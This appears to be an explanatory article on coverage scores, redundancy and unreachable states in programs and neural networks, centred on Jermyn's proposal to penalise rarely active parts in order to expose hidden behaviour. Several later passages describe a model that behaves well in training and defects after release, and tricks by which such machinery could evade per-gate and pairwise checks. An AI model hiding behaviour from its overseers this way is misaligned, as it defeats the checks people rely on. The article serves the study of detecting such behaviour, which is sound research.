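# Redundant computation, unreachable states and coverage scores in programs and neural networks

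## What does it mean to score a program or a neural network by how much of it has been exercised?

A coverage score measures how much of a system's internals a set of inputs has exercised. Software engineers have calculated such scores for programs since the 1960s, and researchers have calculated them for neural networks since 2017. The scores become hard to read when a system does the same calculation in two places, as this short program does:

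```
def is_large(n):
    first = n > 10
    second = n > 10
    if first != second:
        report_mismatch()
    return first
```

The program takes a whole number, compares it with 10, and then makes the same comparison again. It runs `report_mismatch` only if the two results differ. Both comparisons use the same number and threshold, and nothing changes the number in between, so, barring a fault in the machine, `first` and `second` always match and no input a tester tries will run `report_mismatch`.

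A tool that counts the mismatch line as code to exercise will therefore show a gap no matter how many tests the tester runs. This gap is harmless, but code that the tests could have reached but didn't leaves a gap that looks the same, and that code may do something nobody wants.

### Internal states

A *state* is the combination of values that a chosen set of internal parts takes on one input. In a program, the parts are variables. If we choose `first` and `second`, the input 11 puts the program in the state (true, true) and the input 3 puts it in (false, false).

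A Boolean circuit is made of gates connected so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others. Each gate takes inputs that are 0 or 1 (false or true) and produces a 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. An *and* gate gives 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an *or* gate gives 1 when at least one input is 1, and a *not* gate swaps 0 and 1. The circuit's state is a string of 0s and 1s. Programs are closely related to circuits. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for people who check aircraft software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) redraw the logical expressions in source code as gates before working out what the tests have exercised.

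The parts of a neural network are neurons. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron as a computing unit that applies a function to its inputs and passes the result to other neurons. Neurons sit in layers, and each connection between them has a weight, a number that sets the connection's strength and is adjusted by training. The value a neuron outputs on a given input is its *activation*. Activations can take a huge range of values, so testers usually simplify them. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) records any activation above zero as 1 and any other as 0. A network's state then looks just like a circuit's, but activations of 0.01 and 50 are both recorded as 1.

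A *subcircuit* is a subset of a program's or network's parts, with their connections, that carries out one calculation. Adam Jermyn's essay *Training Trace Priors*, which is about finding hidden behaviour in AI models, gives the example of an image classifier with one subcircuit for recognising cats and another for dogs. In the program above, each comparison is a subcircuit one line long. A trained network is not divided into lines, and Pei and colleagues caution that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task.

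### The score as a fraction

To calculate a coverage score, a tester draws up a list of states or parts, runs some inputs, and divides:

coverage score = (listed items that at least one input has exercised) ÷ (all listed items)

A coverage score depends heavily on what it counts. The developers of the database engine SQLite give the example of a line of C that adds one to `d` if `a` is greater than `b` and `c` is not 25. Statement coverage counts lines of code, so a single test covers the line, even if the condition is false and `d` never changes. Branch coverage counts both directions of every branching instruction, so the same line needs at least three tests.

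For neural networks, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the fraction of neurons whose activation has risen above a threshold on at least one input. In their example, a picture of a red car activates five neurons out of eight, for a score of 0.625. (Their printed formula requires activation on every input, which contradicts the accompanying text. *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing networks, gives the intended version.) A tester learns very little about a network from ordinary code coverage, because the same lines of arithmetic run whatever the input, and what the network has learned is in the weights. On most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

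Neuron coverage is a form of *single-unit coverage*, which measures each gate, condition or neuron separately. *Joint coverage* measures combinations of values across several of them. Suppose one test of the decision "A or B" makes A true and B false, and another makes A false and B true. Each condition has been both true and false, so what Hayhurst and colleagues call condition coverage is 100%. Multiple condition coverage, the joint version, counts all four combinations, and the tests have exercised only two. Despite the full condition coverage, neither test makes the decision false, which happens only when both conditions are false.

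Pei and colleagues motivate their work with a similar example. They imagine a classifier that has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and that mistakes a clown's face for a car. A photograph of an ordinary face would activate the first neuron and a photograph of a red car would activate the second, so neuron coverage would count both as covered. Because it tracks each neuron separately, it would not record whether any test had activated both at once, as a red nose would.

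Ma and colleagues do list such combinations. Their toy example has four neurons and four test inputs:

| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four neurons has been both on and off, so single-unit coverage is 8 out of 8. The neurons form six pairs with four on/off combinations each, and the tests exercise 20 of these 24 combinations (83.3%). The missing four are the two in which neurons 1 and 3 differ and the two in which neurons 2 and 4 differ. The tests exercise 4 of the 16 possible on/off patterns across all four neurons (25%).

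Joint lists get long quickly, since *n* two-valued parts have 2ⁿ combinations. An exercise from Hayhurst and colleagues uses an expression with 36 inputs. Trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, and real aircraft software contains expressions with more than 36 conditions. Ma and colleagues restrict the list to pairs in their experiments, which keeps it much shorter, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still warns of heavy computation on large networks.

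### Why inspect a system this way

Hayhurst and colleagues point out that testing software against its requirements cannot confirm that the code does nothing else. Code that no requirement called for may never run during such tests, and it may be unsafe. A coverage score draws attention to this code, so the aviation standard they explain requires coverage as well as requirements-based tests. For the most critical software, it requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition can independently change the outcome of its decision. For "A or B", this takes three tests, while testing every combination of values takes four. NASA asks for 100% MC/DC in its own safety-critical software.

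Jermyn's essay carries the argument over to AI. Suppose a model behaves well in training and plans to do something else after release. It needs some machinery to notice the change and act on it. If that machinery had swung into action during training, the model's performance would have suffered and training would have moved on to a better model, so the machinery must have stayed idle. Parts that rarely activate deserve suspicion, according to *Training Trace Priors*, because training never vetted them. (Jermyn goes on to propose penalising models for having such parts.)

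This is a stronger reason to inspect idle parts than to trust busy ones. A commenter on the essay describes a model that learns addition only from single-digit sums with the smaller number first. Given 10 + 2, it answers 12. Although the input is unlike anything in training, the model may well be running its usual algorithm, with no part active for the first time. Harmful behaviour could likewise arise when well-exercised parts process a new input, and full coverage would not reveal it. Jermyn accepts the point and makes a narrower claim, that deception requires hidden behaviour "suitably defined", though that definition has yet to be found. Parts can also be idle for harmless reasons. If few training pictures contain dogs, the dog subcircuit will be inactive most of the time.

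### Reached, unreached and unreachable

A state is *reached* if at least one input tried so far has produced it, and *unreached* otherwise. It is *reachable* if at least one allowed input produces it, and *unreachable* otherwise. A state missing from a coverage report is unreached, but it may or may not be reachable.

Pei and colleagues sketch a program with a bug that appears only when the input is exactly `0xdeadbeef`. If inputs are 32 bits long, that is one value among about 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting it. After a million random tests, this program and `is_large` will each very probably have one piece of code that has never run. A tester can't tell from the coverage scores that the right input would trigger a bug in the first program, while the unexecuted code in `is_large` can never run.

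The same doubt applies to the neurons in the table. Neurons 1 and 3 may be copies that will never differ, or they might differ on a fifth test. AdaCore's *Detecting Unreachable Code and Dead Code*, a guide from a company that makes programming tools, cautions that code that did not run in testing may still be reachable, because the tests may have gaps. Hayhurst and colleagues give four possible causes for unexecuted code: poor tests, inadequate requirements, dead code, and code that the developers deliberately deactivated.

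Whether a state is unreachable also depends on which inputs are allowed. For `is_large`, the answer is the same for every whole number. But an image classifier accepts any grid of pixel values, including pure static, even though its training may have contained only photographs. A state that no photograph produces might appear when the input is static. "Unreachable" can therefore mean that no input produces the state, or only that no input of the kind used in training does, which is a much weaker claim. Testers choose between these meanings, even if they don't say so. Pei and colleagues search for inputs that activate new neurons, but allow only realistic changes, such as darkening a whole picture or covering part of it with a black rectangle. A neuron that stays off under those restrictions might activate without them.

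This difference matters for a model that behaves well only in training. Suppose the model contains a gate that outputs 1 when the model has been released. No input of the kind used in training turns the gate on, but inputs after release do. An inspector who relied on the training data to call that state unreachable would dismiss the very state they should be looking for. Training records can't even establish that no input of the training kind turns the gate on, because they cover only a finite sample. The next photograph of the same general kind might produce a state that the first million did not.

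### Redundant, dead and unreachable code

*Redundancy* is the presence of parts whose values are fixed, or nearly fixed, by other parts. Programmers also call code that seems to serve no purpose "unreachable" or "dead", but disagree on what the words mean. MISRA C, a set of rules for writing critical software in C, calls code *unreachable* if it cannot run and *dead* if it runs but has no effect on the program's behaviour. Traditionally, according to AdaCore, "dead code" meant code that cannot run, and code that runs without effect was called "useless code". MITRE's *CWE-561*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, still defines dead code as code that can never run. Its October 2026 revision says that people interpret the term in several ways and that work on the ambiguity is planned. The MISRA C meanings are more useful here because they distinguish the two cases.

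In those terms, the call to `report_mismatch` is unreachable code. MITRE's *CWE-1164* gives an example of dead code, a program that stores a name in a variable and immediately overwrites it. The first assignment runs every time but makes no difference. Code of either kind may or may not be a problem. Apple once shipped a security library in which a stray jump instruction made part of a certificate check unreachable, and MITRE lists this as a flaw that let attackers get past the check. But the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) makes an exception in its C coding standard for code that looks dead but may make software more resilient.

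Code can be redundant without being dead or unreachable. Suppose a program calculates 2 × *y* and also *y* + *y*, and returns the sum of the two. Both calculations run on every input, and deleting either would halve the answer. They are still redundant, because each value can be worked out from the other. A program can also have unreachable states without having unreachable code. If we delete the mismatch check from `is_large`, every remaining line runs on the first test, but still no number makes `first` true and `second` false.

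## Why does computing the same thing twice make some internal states impossible?

Suppose two gates in a circuit, A and B, compute the same function *f* of the circuit's input. On any input *x*, both gates output *f*(*x*), so the pair is in state (0, 0) or (1, 1). No input, even one unlike the training data, can produce (0, 1) or (1, 0), because *f*(*x*) would have to be both 0 and 1. If *f* outputs 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, the pair can reach exactly two of its four joint states.

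The *achievable coverage* is the highest coverage score that any set of allowed inputs could reach. For this pair it is 50%. A tester who runs one input that makes *f* 0 and another that makes it 1 has observed every reachable state, but half of the listed states are still missing from the report.

The two calculations can look different. One part of a circuit might calculate "p or q" while another, wired differently, calculates "not (not p and not q)". Their results match for all four combinations of p and q.

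A and B must share some of their input for a state to be impossible. If A reads only the first half of the input and B only the second half, a tester who may choose any input can set each half separately and get all four states. Mishchenko and Brayton (2007) study the same effect in chip design in *SAT-Based Complete Don’t-Care Computation for Network Optimization*. They call a combination of values that the circuit never sends to a gate a "satisfiability don't-care", because the designer need not care what the gate would do with it. They name reconvergence, where paths from one signal split and later meet again, as a major source of don't-cares. In the simplest case, from the textbook *Boolean Circuit Rewiring* (Lam, Tang and colleagues, 2016), one signal feeds both inputs of an *and* gate, so the gate never receives (1, 0) or (0, 1).

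### Copies of larger subcircuits

A subcircuit can have many output bits. Suppose it has *n*, and that they are independent in the sense that each of the 2ⁿ possible patterns appears on some input. If the circuit contains *r* copies, there are *rn* output bits in all, and a joint list has 2ʳⁿ entries. But the pattern in one copy fixes the pattern in all the others, so only 2ⁿ entries are reachable:

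reachable share = 2ⁿ ÷ 2ʳⁿ = 1 ÷ 2ⁿ⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾

Two copies of a ten-bit subcircuit can reach 1,024 of 1,048,576 joint states, or 1 in 1,024. Adding a third copy cuts the reachable share to about 1 in a million, although the circuit still does only one calculation.

The four-neuron example from Ma and colleagues fits this formula. If the neurons that matched in all four tests are copies, the network consists of two copies of a two-bit subcircuit and can reach only 4 of its 16 patterns. The 25% score from the four tests would then be the highest possible.

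### The effect of looking at more parts together

Testers can seldom list every state of a whole circuit, so they look at groups of *k* gates. If a circuit has *G* gates, two of which are copies of each other, and its *G* − 1 distinct calculations can take every combination of values, we can work out what share of the listed *k*-gate states is impossible.

Only groups that contain both copies have impossible states. If we pick a group at random, the first copy is in it with probability *k*/*G*. Given that it is, the second copy has *k* − 1 of the remaining *G* − 1 places open to it. The share of groups with both copies is therefore *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ *G*(*G* − 1). In each of those groups, the copies disagree in exactly half of the 2ᵏ listed states. Every group has the same number of listed states, so:

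impossible share = *k*(*k* − 1) ÷ 2*G*(*G* − 1)

Direct counting gives the same answers for ten gates. The 45 pairs have four states each, or 180 in all. Only the duplicated pair has impossible states, and it has two, or 1.1% of the 180. The 120 groups of three have 960 states in all. Eight of those groups contain both copies and have four impossible states each, for a total of 32, or 3.3%. All ten gates together have 1,024 states, and half of them, 512, are impossible.

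The table compares this circuit with one whose ten gates consist of five duplicated pairs.

| Gates examined together | Impossible share, one duplicated pair | Impossible share, five duplicated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 50% | 96.9% |

The share of impossible states grows with group size because adding gates to a group can't make an impossible state possible. If A = 0 and B = 1 is impossible, it stays impossible whether C is 0 or 1. Larger groups are also more likely to contain both copies.

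The larger the circuit, the smaller the share of two-gate states that a duplicated pair makes impossible. With 1,000 gates and one duplicated pair, about one in a million of the listed two-gate states is impossible. Even if the 1,000 gates form 500 duplicated pairs, only 0.05% are impossible. Duplication alone therefore can't explain a low pairwise score on a large system. It can explain why the last few two-gate states are never covered, and why a score based on the whole state can't get near 100%.

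### Single-unit scores and backup components

The formula gives zero for *k* = 1. Each copy outputs 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, so a set of tests can exercise both values of both gates. Copying a gate also doesn't make it harder to satisfy the rule Jermyn prefers in *Training Trace Priors*, which requires each gate to be true at least *q* times and false at least *q* times over the last *N* evaluations. The copy has the same counts as the original, so it passes whenever the original does.

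Duplication changes what a single-unit score measures, because a duplicated calculation counts more than once. If five of ten neurons are copies of one another and the other five all do different things, the ten neurons perform six distinct calculations. An input that activates only the five copies scores 50% for neuron coverage, while an input that activates only one of the other neurons scores 10%. A tester who picks inputs by their score will favour the first, even though each input exercises just one distinct calculation.

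Single-unit coverage is also affected when a later part compares the copies. In `is_large`, the comparison `first != second` is itself a condition, and it can never be true, so condition coverage can't reach 100% either.

A *backup component* changes the output only when another part fails or is removed. Suppose a gate turns on only after such a failure, and no allowed input causes one. The gate always outputs 0, so even a score that counts the states of single gates includes an impossible one. If the other gates are independent, the impossible share for groups of *k* gates in a circuit of *G* gates is *k* ÷ 2*G*, because *k*/*G* of the groups contain the backup and half of their listed states have it switched on. In a circuit of ten gates, that is 5% for single gates and 10% for pairs. A duplicated pair of gates instead makes no single-gate states impossible and 1.1% of the pair states impossible.

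Some backups, however, run all the time but make little difference until they are needed. GPT-2 small, an early language model, contains examples. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studies how it picks the right name to finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Three attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, contribute much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Disabling all three lowered that preference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures one of these backups. In the intact model, this head already attends strongly to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the preference. When the main heads are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero. A score that recorded only activity would probably count the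 backup as exercised even in the intact model.

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, and they lower it less when the main heads are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is always present in the intact model, so some of what looks like backup may only be the opposition weakening.

### Weaker ties

Two gates can rule out joint states without being copies of each other. If A tests whether *n* is greater than 10 and B tests whether it is greater than 5, A can't be true while B is false, so only three of the four joint states are reachable. This implication rules out half as many states as duplication does, so the formula above applies with 4 in place of 2.

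If B instead tests whether *n* is 10 or less, its value is always the opposite of A's. The reachable states are then (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the states in which the gates have equal values are impossible. Achievable coverage is 50%, as it is for copies. A tool that detected duplicates by searching for gates with equal values would miss this pair, even though each gate's value determines the other's.

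In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, a report for the US aviation regulator, Chilenski (2001) describes such ties between the conditions in a decision as strong or weak coupling. Conditions are strongly coupled if changing one always changes the others, as with X = 0 and X ≠ 0, and weakly coupled if changing one only sometimes changes the others. In Chilenski's example of weak coupling, "X = 0 or X = 1 or X = 3", moving X from 0 to 1 changes the first two conditions, but moving it from 0 to 2 changes only the first. X can't equal two numbers at once, so at most one condition is true, and only four of the eight joint states are reachable.

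Some dependencies appear only among three or more gates. Suppose gate C outputs 1 exactly when gates A and B differ, an operation called *exclusive or* (XOR). If A and B are independent, every pair of the three gates can reach all four of its states, so pairwise coverage can reach 100%. But the values of any two gates determine the third, so the three gates together can reach only four of their eight states.

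A neural network can have many impossible states without containing any copies. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, count the reachable on/off patterns of networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and an offset. If the total is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the total. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If the network's input is two numbers, each input is a point on a plane, and each neuron in the first layer is on for points on one side of a straight line. These lines divide the plane into regions, each with its own on/off pattern, and a pattern without a region is unreachable.

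For one layer of *m* neurons and *n* input numbers, with the lines (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) in general position, the number of reachable patterns is:

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *n*)

Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *m*. "General position" excludes coincidences such as parallel lines or three lines through one point, and therefore also excludes copies. With one input number, ten neurons can reach 11 of their 1,024 patterns, which is close to the 1 in 100 mark even though no neuron is duplicated. With two input numbers, they can reach 56. Any two of those neurons can reach all four of their joint states, because two crossing lines cut a plane into four regions, but any three can reach only seven of eight. If there are at least as many input numbers as neurons, and the inputs can be any numbers, all the patterns are reachable.

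A network may use few of its joint states because its input has too few dimensions to change the neurons' values independently. A tester who finds that few joint states are used therefore can't conclude that the network computes the same thing twice.

### Copies that nearly always agree

Suppose A tests whether *n* is greater than 10 and B tests whether it is greater than 10.001. A and B give the same result for every whole number. If decimals are allowed, 10.0005 makes A true and B false, a state that is unreachable with whole numbers. With inputs drawn evenly from 0 to 20, this happens once in 20,000 tries, so a run of 1,000 random tests has a 95% chance of missing it.

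Copies can also be noisy, each making occasional mistakes of its own. Then either copy can be 1 while the other is 0, so all four states are reachable and achievable coverage is 100%. If the copies disagree with probability *d*, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *N* independent tests is (1 − *d*)ᴺ. When disagreement is rare, the score can therefore stay at 50% for a long time even though 100% is achievable. Two detectors in a trained network may well be related in this way, but how much redundancy real networks contain has to be measured.

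### Measuring redundancy with entropy

Counting reachable states treats a disagreement that happens once in a billion inputs the same as one that happens every other time. Information theory offers a measure that takes frequency into account. The *entropy* of a part is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the part's possible values, and *p* is the probability of each. A gate that is 1 half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A gate that is 1 on only 1% of inputs has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because guessing 0 is nearly always right. The joint entropy of several parts is the same sum taken over their joint states.

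*Total correlation* is the sum of the parts' entropies minus their joint entropy. For two gates:

total correlation = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

If gates A and B are copies and each outputs 1 half the time, each has an entropy of 1 bit. Their joint state is (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time, so the joint entropy is also 1 bit, and the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two independent gates with the same frequencies have a joint entropy of 2 bits and a total correlation of 0.

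*Multivariate information measures* (2011) shows that one can also compute the total by taking the parts one at a time and summing the information each shares with those before it. Each extra copy of a 50/50 gate adds 1 bit, so *n* copies give *n* − 1 bits. *Total Correlation*, a documentation page for the information-theory software library dit, lists this result. It also lists 1 bit for the XOR trio and 0 for the two inputs alone, so the measure detects the dependence that pairwise coverage misses.

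In the simplest case, total correlation directly gives the maximum coverage. If a ten-bit subcircuit's patterns are equally likely, two copies of it have a total correlation of 10 bits and can reach only 1 in 2¹⁰ of their combined states.

This match no longer holds when the input frequencies change. If the inputs to `is_large` are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, each equally frequent, each comparison is true half the time and the total correlation is 1 bit. If they run from 1 to 1,000, each comparison is true 99% of the time and the total correlation falls to 0.08 bits. If they run from 1 to 10, both comparisons are always false and the total correlation is 0. The program and its impossible states, (true, false) and (false, true), are the same in all three cases. Total correlation can also be high when every state is possible, as with noisy copies. Two gates that are each true half the time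 but disagree on 1% of inputs have a total correlation of 0.92 bits.

A measure that ignores frequency avoids both errors. *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (Nair, 2011) deals with control systems, where a guarantee may have to hold every time and not just on average. Nair calls variables "unrelated" if every combination of their individual values can occur. The Hartley entropy measures uncertainty without probabilities, by taking the logarithm of the number of possible values. Substituting it into the formula for total correlation gives a quantity that Nair traces to earlier work. If each gate can take both values, this quantity is log₂(listed joint states ÷ reachable joint states), which is achievable coverage on a logarithmic scale.

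| Two gates | Reachable joint states | Total correlation (bits) | Hartley version (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 1 half the time | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies, 1 half the time | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies, 1 on 1% of inputs | 2 of 4 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Opposites, each 1 half the time | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One implies the other, three states equally likely | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Noisy copies, disagreeing on 1% of inputs | 4 of 4 | 0.92 | 0 |

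The Hartley version is the right one for setting a coverage ceiling, but calculating it requires already knowing which states are reachable. Total correlation requires only frequencies, which a tester can estimate by running inputs, but not for many parts at once. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes estimating the joint distribution from samples as intractable when a network has many neurons.

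Small samples can mislead even for two gates. The noisy copies in the last row have a 37% chance of agreeing on every one of 100 random inputs. If they do, a tester who estimates either measure from those inputs will get the same result as for exact copies.

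## What happens when training rewards a model for visiting all its states?

Testers usually calculate coverage once a system is finished. In 2022 Adam Jermyn proposed using it during training to avoid models with parts that never do anything. *Training Trace Priors* describes the idea for Boolean circuits. A *prior* here is a weighting of candidate circuits, separate from how well they do the task. A *trace* records the value of every gate as the circuit processes an input. A training trace prior gives a circuit more weight if its gates take varied values on the training data. Jermyn first looked at one gate at a time and later at groups of gates, where duplicated calculations become a problem.

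### One gate at a time

The first version uses the entropy of each gate:

weight ∝ 2^(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_G)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", *G* is the number of gates, and H₁ is the entropy of the first gate in bits. Jermyn writes the same formula with natural logarithms. A gate that is 1 on half of the training inputs doubles the circuit's weight, and a gate that never changes leaves the weight unchanged. Jermyn exempts wires that supply constants, because a circuit may need fixed values in its calculations.

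Every fair gate doubles a circuit's weight, so a circuit could gain weight just by adding gates, and a copy of an existing gate would count as much as a gate that did something new. Jermyn therefore intends the prior to be used in addition to another one, such as a preference for simple circuits.

The entropy version disfavors parts that handle rare inputs. If 1% of the training pictures contain dogs, a gate that detects dogs multiplies the weight by only 1.06. Training could then favor a circuit that mixes the processing of cats and dogs over one that keeps them separate. Jermyn worries that strong pressure to perform well could produce models that scramble their calculations to avoid the penalty.

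Developers of large language models have met a similar problem. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Routers tend to overuse some experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training software calculates this penalty over only a few passages of text at a time. If those passages are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code across every expert, so no expert can specialise in it. When the penalty was calculated over a much larger and more varied batch, experts specialised by subject, and the score of a model with 15 billion parameters on a set of school maths problems rose from 48.1% to 54.3%. An expert is far bigger than a gate, but the result supports Jermyn's concern that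 forcing even use discourages specialisation.

Jermyn's remedy is to penalise only gates that hardly ever change:

weight ∝ exp(−Σ [*p*ᵐ + (1 − *p*)ᵐ])

The sum runs over all the gates, *p* is the fraction of training inputs on which a gate outputs 1, and *m* is a number chosen in advance. A constant gate adds 1 to the penalty whatever *m* is. With *m* = 20, a gate that outputs 1 on half the inputs adds about 0.000002, one that does so on 20% adds 0.01, and one that does so on 1% adds 0.82. Raising *m* reduces the penalty for gates that rarely output 1.

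The formula is meant to approximate the counting rule that Jermyn prefers, in which each gate must take each value at least *q* times in *N* samples. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *q* is 50. The dog gate has been on about 100 times and passes, while a gate that turns on only after the model's release has never been on and fails. To get the same result from the formula, *m* has to be several times *N*/*q*, or close to 1,000 here. (Jermyn suggests log(*N*/*q*), which is much too small. It would make *m* about 5, and the dog gate would still receive 95% of the penalty for a constant gate.)

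A gate that fails this test may still be harmless. In `is_large`, the comparison of the two results is always false. Jermyn says in a comment that a subcircuit with a constant output should become a constant wire. Making that change in this program would remove the mismatch check.

### From circuits to neural networks

A commenter on the essay argues that such a penalty could stop a neural network from learning. The network starts with random weights, which make its neurons' activity lopsided, and training can change them only gradually. If the penalty for departing from 50/50 is strong, training may first push the network into some scrambled arrangement that satisfies the penalty, and only then teach it the task. Honest and deceptive models would both have gone through this scrambling, so the penalty would no longer favour honest ones. Jermyn replies that this is a reason to reject the entropy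 version, which the counting rule replaces, but concedes that the step from circuits to networks is "pretty nontrivial".

The same commenter doubts that the counting rule can be used in ordinary training, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. In the essay, Jermyn suggests strengthening a neuron's outgoing weights the first *q* times it is active and the first *q* times it is inactive. The commenter raises evolutionary search as an alternative, and Jermyn agrees it would work.

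Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization*, had already trained networks with a smooth reward of this kind. They marked every neuron as unused at the start of each pass through the training data. Training rewarded higher outputs from unused neurons, and a neuron dropped out of the reward once its output passed a threshold. This resembles Jermyn's rule with *q* = 1, except that it never requires a neuron to be off.

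The reward raised accuracy from 76.6% to 77.8% on photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. In another experiment, Tian and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture, such as sketches, and tested them on three others. The reward raised average accuracy for all four training styles, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. Encouraging a network to use every neuron therefore does not necessarily stop it from learning. However, the experiments measured accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, and none of the networks had a hidden behaviour that the reward could remove.

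### Comparison with speed priors

Jermyn also compared the one-gate prior with *speed priors*, which favour models that reach their answers quickly. The essay *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents the hope behind them as a conjecture: planning to deceive takes one more step than planning to do the task, so the fastest model that does the task well won't be deceptive.

Jermyn measures speed by a circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Both the speed prior and the one-gate prior favour storing a result that never changes in training over calculating it each time. For example, if some pairs of particles in a physics simulator never interact in training, both favour a circuit that leaves those interactions out. But only the one-gate prior penalises a constant calculation that lies off the longest path. The speed prior also favours tables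 of memorised answers, because looking up an answer can be faster than working it out. The one-gate prior doesn't favour them, because it doesn't penalise depth.

Two copies of a subcircuit can run side by side without adding depth, so the speed prior, like the one-gate prior, doesn't penalise duplication.

### Several gates together

A model can pass any test that checks gates one at a time and still contain something hidden. The commenter who raised the learning problem describes a network with two halves, in which each neuron in one half always has the opposite value to its partner in the other. For each input, a random choice determines which half does the real computation, and the network discards the other half's output. Every neuron is then active half the time, whatever the network calculates.

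Jermyn answers that this trick doubles the size of the circuit, which a preference for simplicity would penalise, and that checking two gates at a time would expose it. The two gates in each pair always have opposite values, so two of their four joint states never occur. The same is true of a harmless pair of opposites, so a check that ignored all redundancy would miss the trick.

Jermyn worries more about a way to hide that takes fewer resources. Suppose a model has learned to work as an interpreter, with repeated units that carry out the steps of a program in turn. One step tests whether the model has been released. The unit that carries out that step may differ from input to input, depending on how long the earlier steps take, so no gate stays constant. Jermyn thinks this would also get past a check of pairs.

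The multi-gate prior looks at larger groups. With *N* training samples, Jermyn estimates that one can measure the joint frequencies of up to *k* = ⌊log₂ *N*⌋ gates, where the brackets mean rounding down. A group of that size has no more joint states than there are samples, which is a bare minimum for seeing them all. A million samples give *k* = 19. The prior is:

weight ∝ exp(−Σ_S Σ_j *p*_S(*j*)ᵐ)

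The first sum runs over every set *S* of *k* gates, and the second over the 2ᵏ joint states of that set. The term *p*_S(*j*) is the fraction of training samples that put the set in state *j*.

With two gates and *m* = 2, there are four possible states. If the gates are independent and fair, each state has a frequency of 1/4, and the inner sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. If the gates are copies of each other, two states have a frequency of 1/2 and the others never occur, so the sum is 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5. A larger sum means a lower weight, so the copies reduce the circuit's weight by 22% even though they hide nothing.

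The table gives the sum for other pairs and for a larger *m*. The last column applies the counting rule to joint states, with the same *N* and *q* as before.

| Two gates | Sum, *m* = 2 | Sum, *m* = 20 | All four states at least 50 times in 10,000 samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, both fair | 0.25 | about 0 | Yes |
| Copies, both fair | 0.5 | about 0 | No |
| Opposites, both fair | 0.5 | about 0 | No |
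| One fair, one always 0 | 0.5 | about 0 | No |
| Independent, each 1 on 1% of inputs | 0.96 | 0.67 | No |
| Copies, 1 on 1% of inputs | 0.98 | 0.82 | No |
| Both always 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

A fair gate and its copy get the same score as a fair gate and one that never turned on in training, so from this pair alone the prior can't distinguish redundancy from a possible hidden trigger. Changing *m* doesn't solve the problem. With *m* = 2, two independent gates for rare inputs score far worse than two fair copies, which brings back the objection about dogs. With *m* = 20, the penalty nearly disappears for fair copies, but also for a fair gate paired with one that never turned on. The counting rule detects every missing state, but it also fails the copies and the independent gates that are seldom on together.

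### Power sums and entropy

Jermyn describes the multi-gate prior as computing an entropy, but the formula adds up powers of the frequencies, which is a related quantity. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats sums of powers and several types of entropy as alternative penalties for uneven use of experts, all of which are lowest when every expert gets an equal share.

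The two measures can still lead to different results in training. When Chen and colleagues trained otherwise identical models, prediction error was similar, at 3.084 with a penalty based on ordinary entropy and 3.098 with one based on squares. But the worst-case imbalance was 0.104 with entropy and 0.610 with squares. The entropy penalty reacts sharply when an expert's share nears zero, whereas squaring a tiny share makes it even smaller. This is a weakness of the power sum for Jermyn's purpose, because a state that never occurs adds nothing to the sum and affects it only by leaving larger shares for the other states.

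### The cost of checking every group

The number of groups grows very quickly with *k*. A circuit of 1,000 gates has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three, and about 7 × 10³⁹ groups of 19. Jermyn concludes that *k* would have to be very small in practice, and that deception could go undetected in groups slightly larger than the largest that anyone can check. The XOR trio is a harmless example of a pattern that checking pairs would miss, because each pair of gates reaches all its states but the three gates together don't.

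### The objection about redundancy

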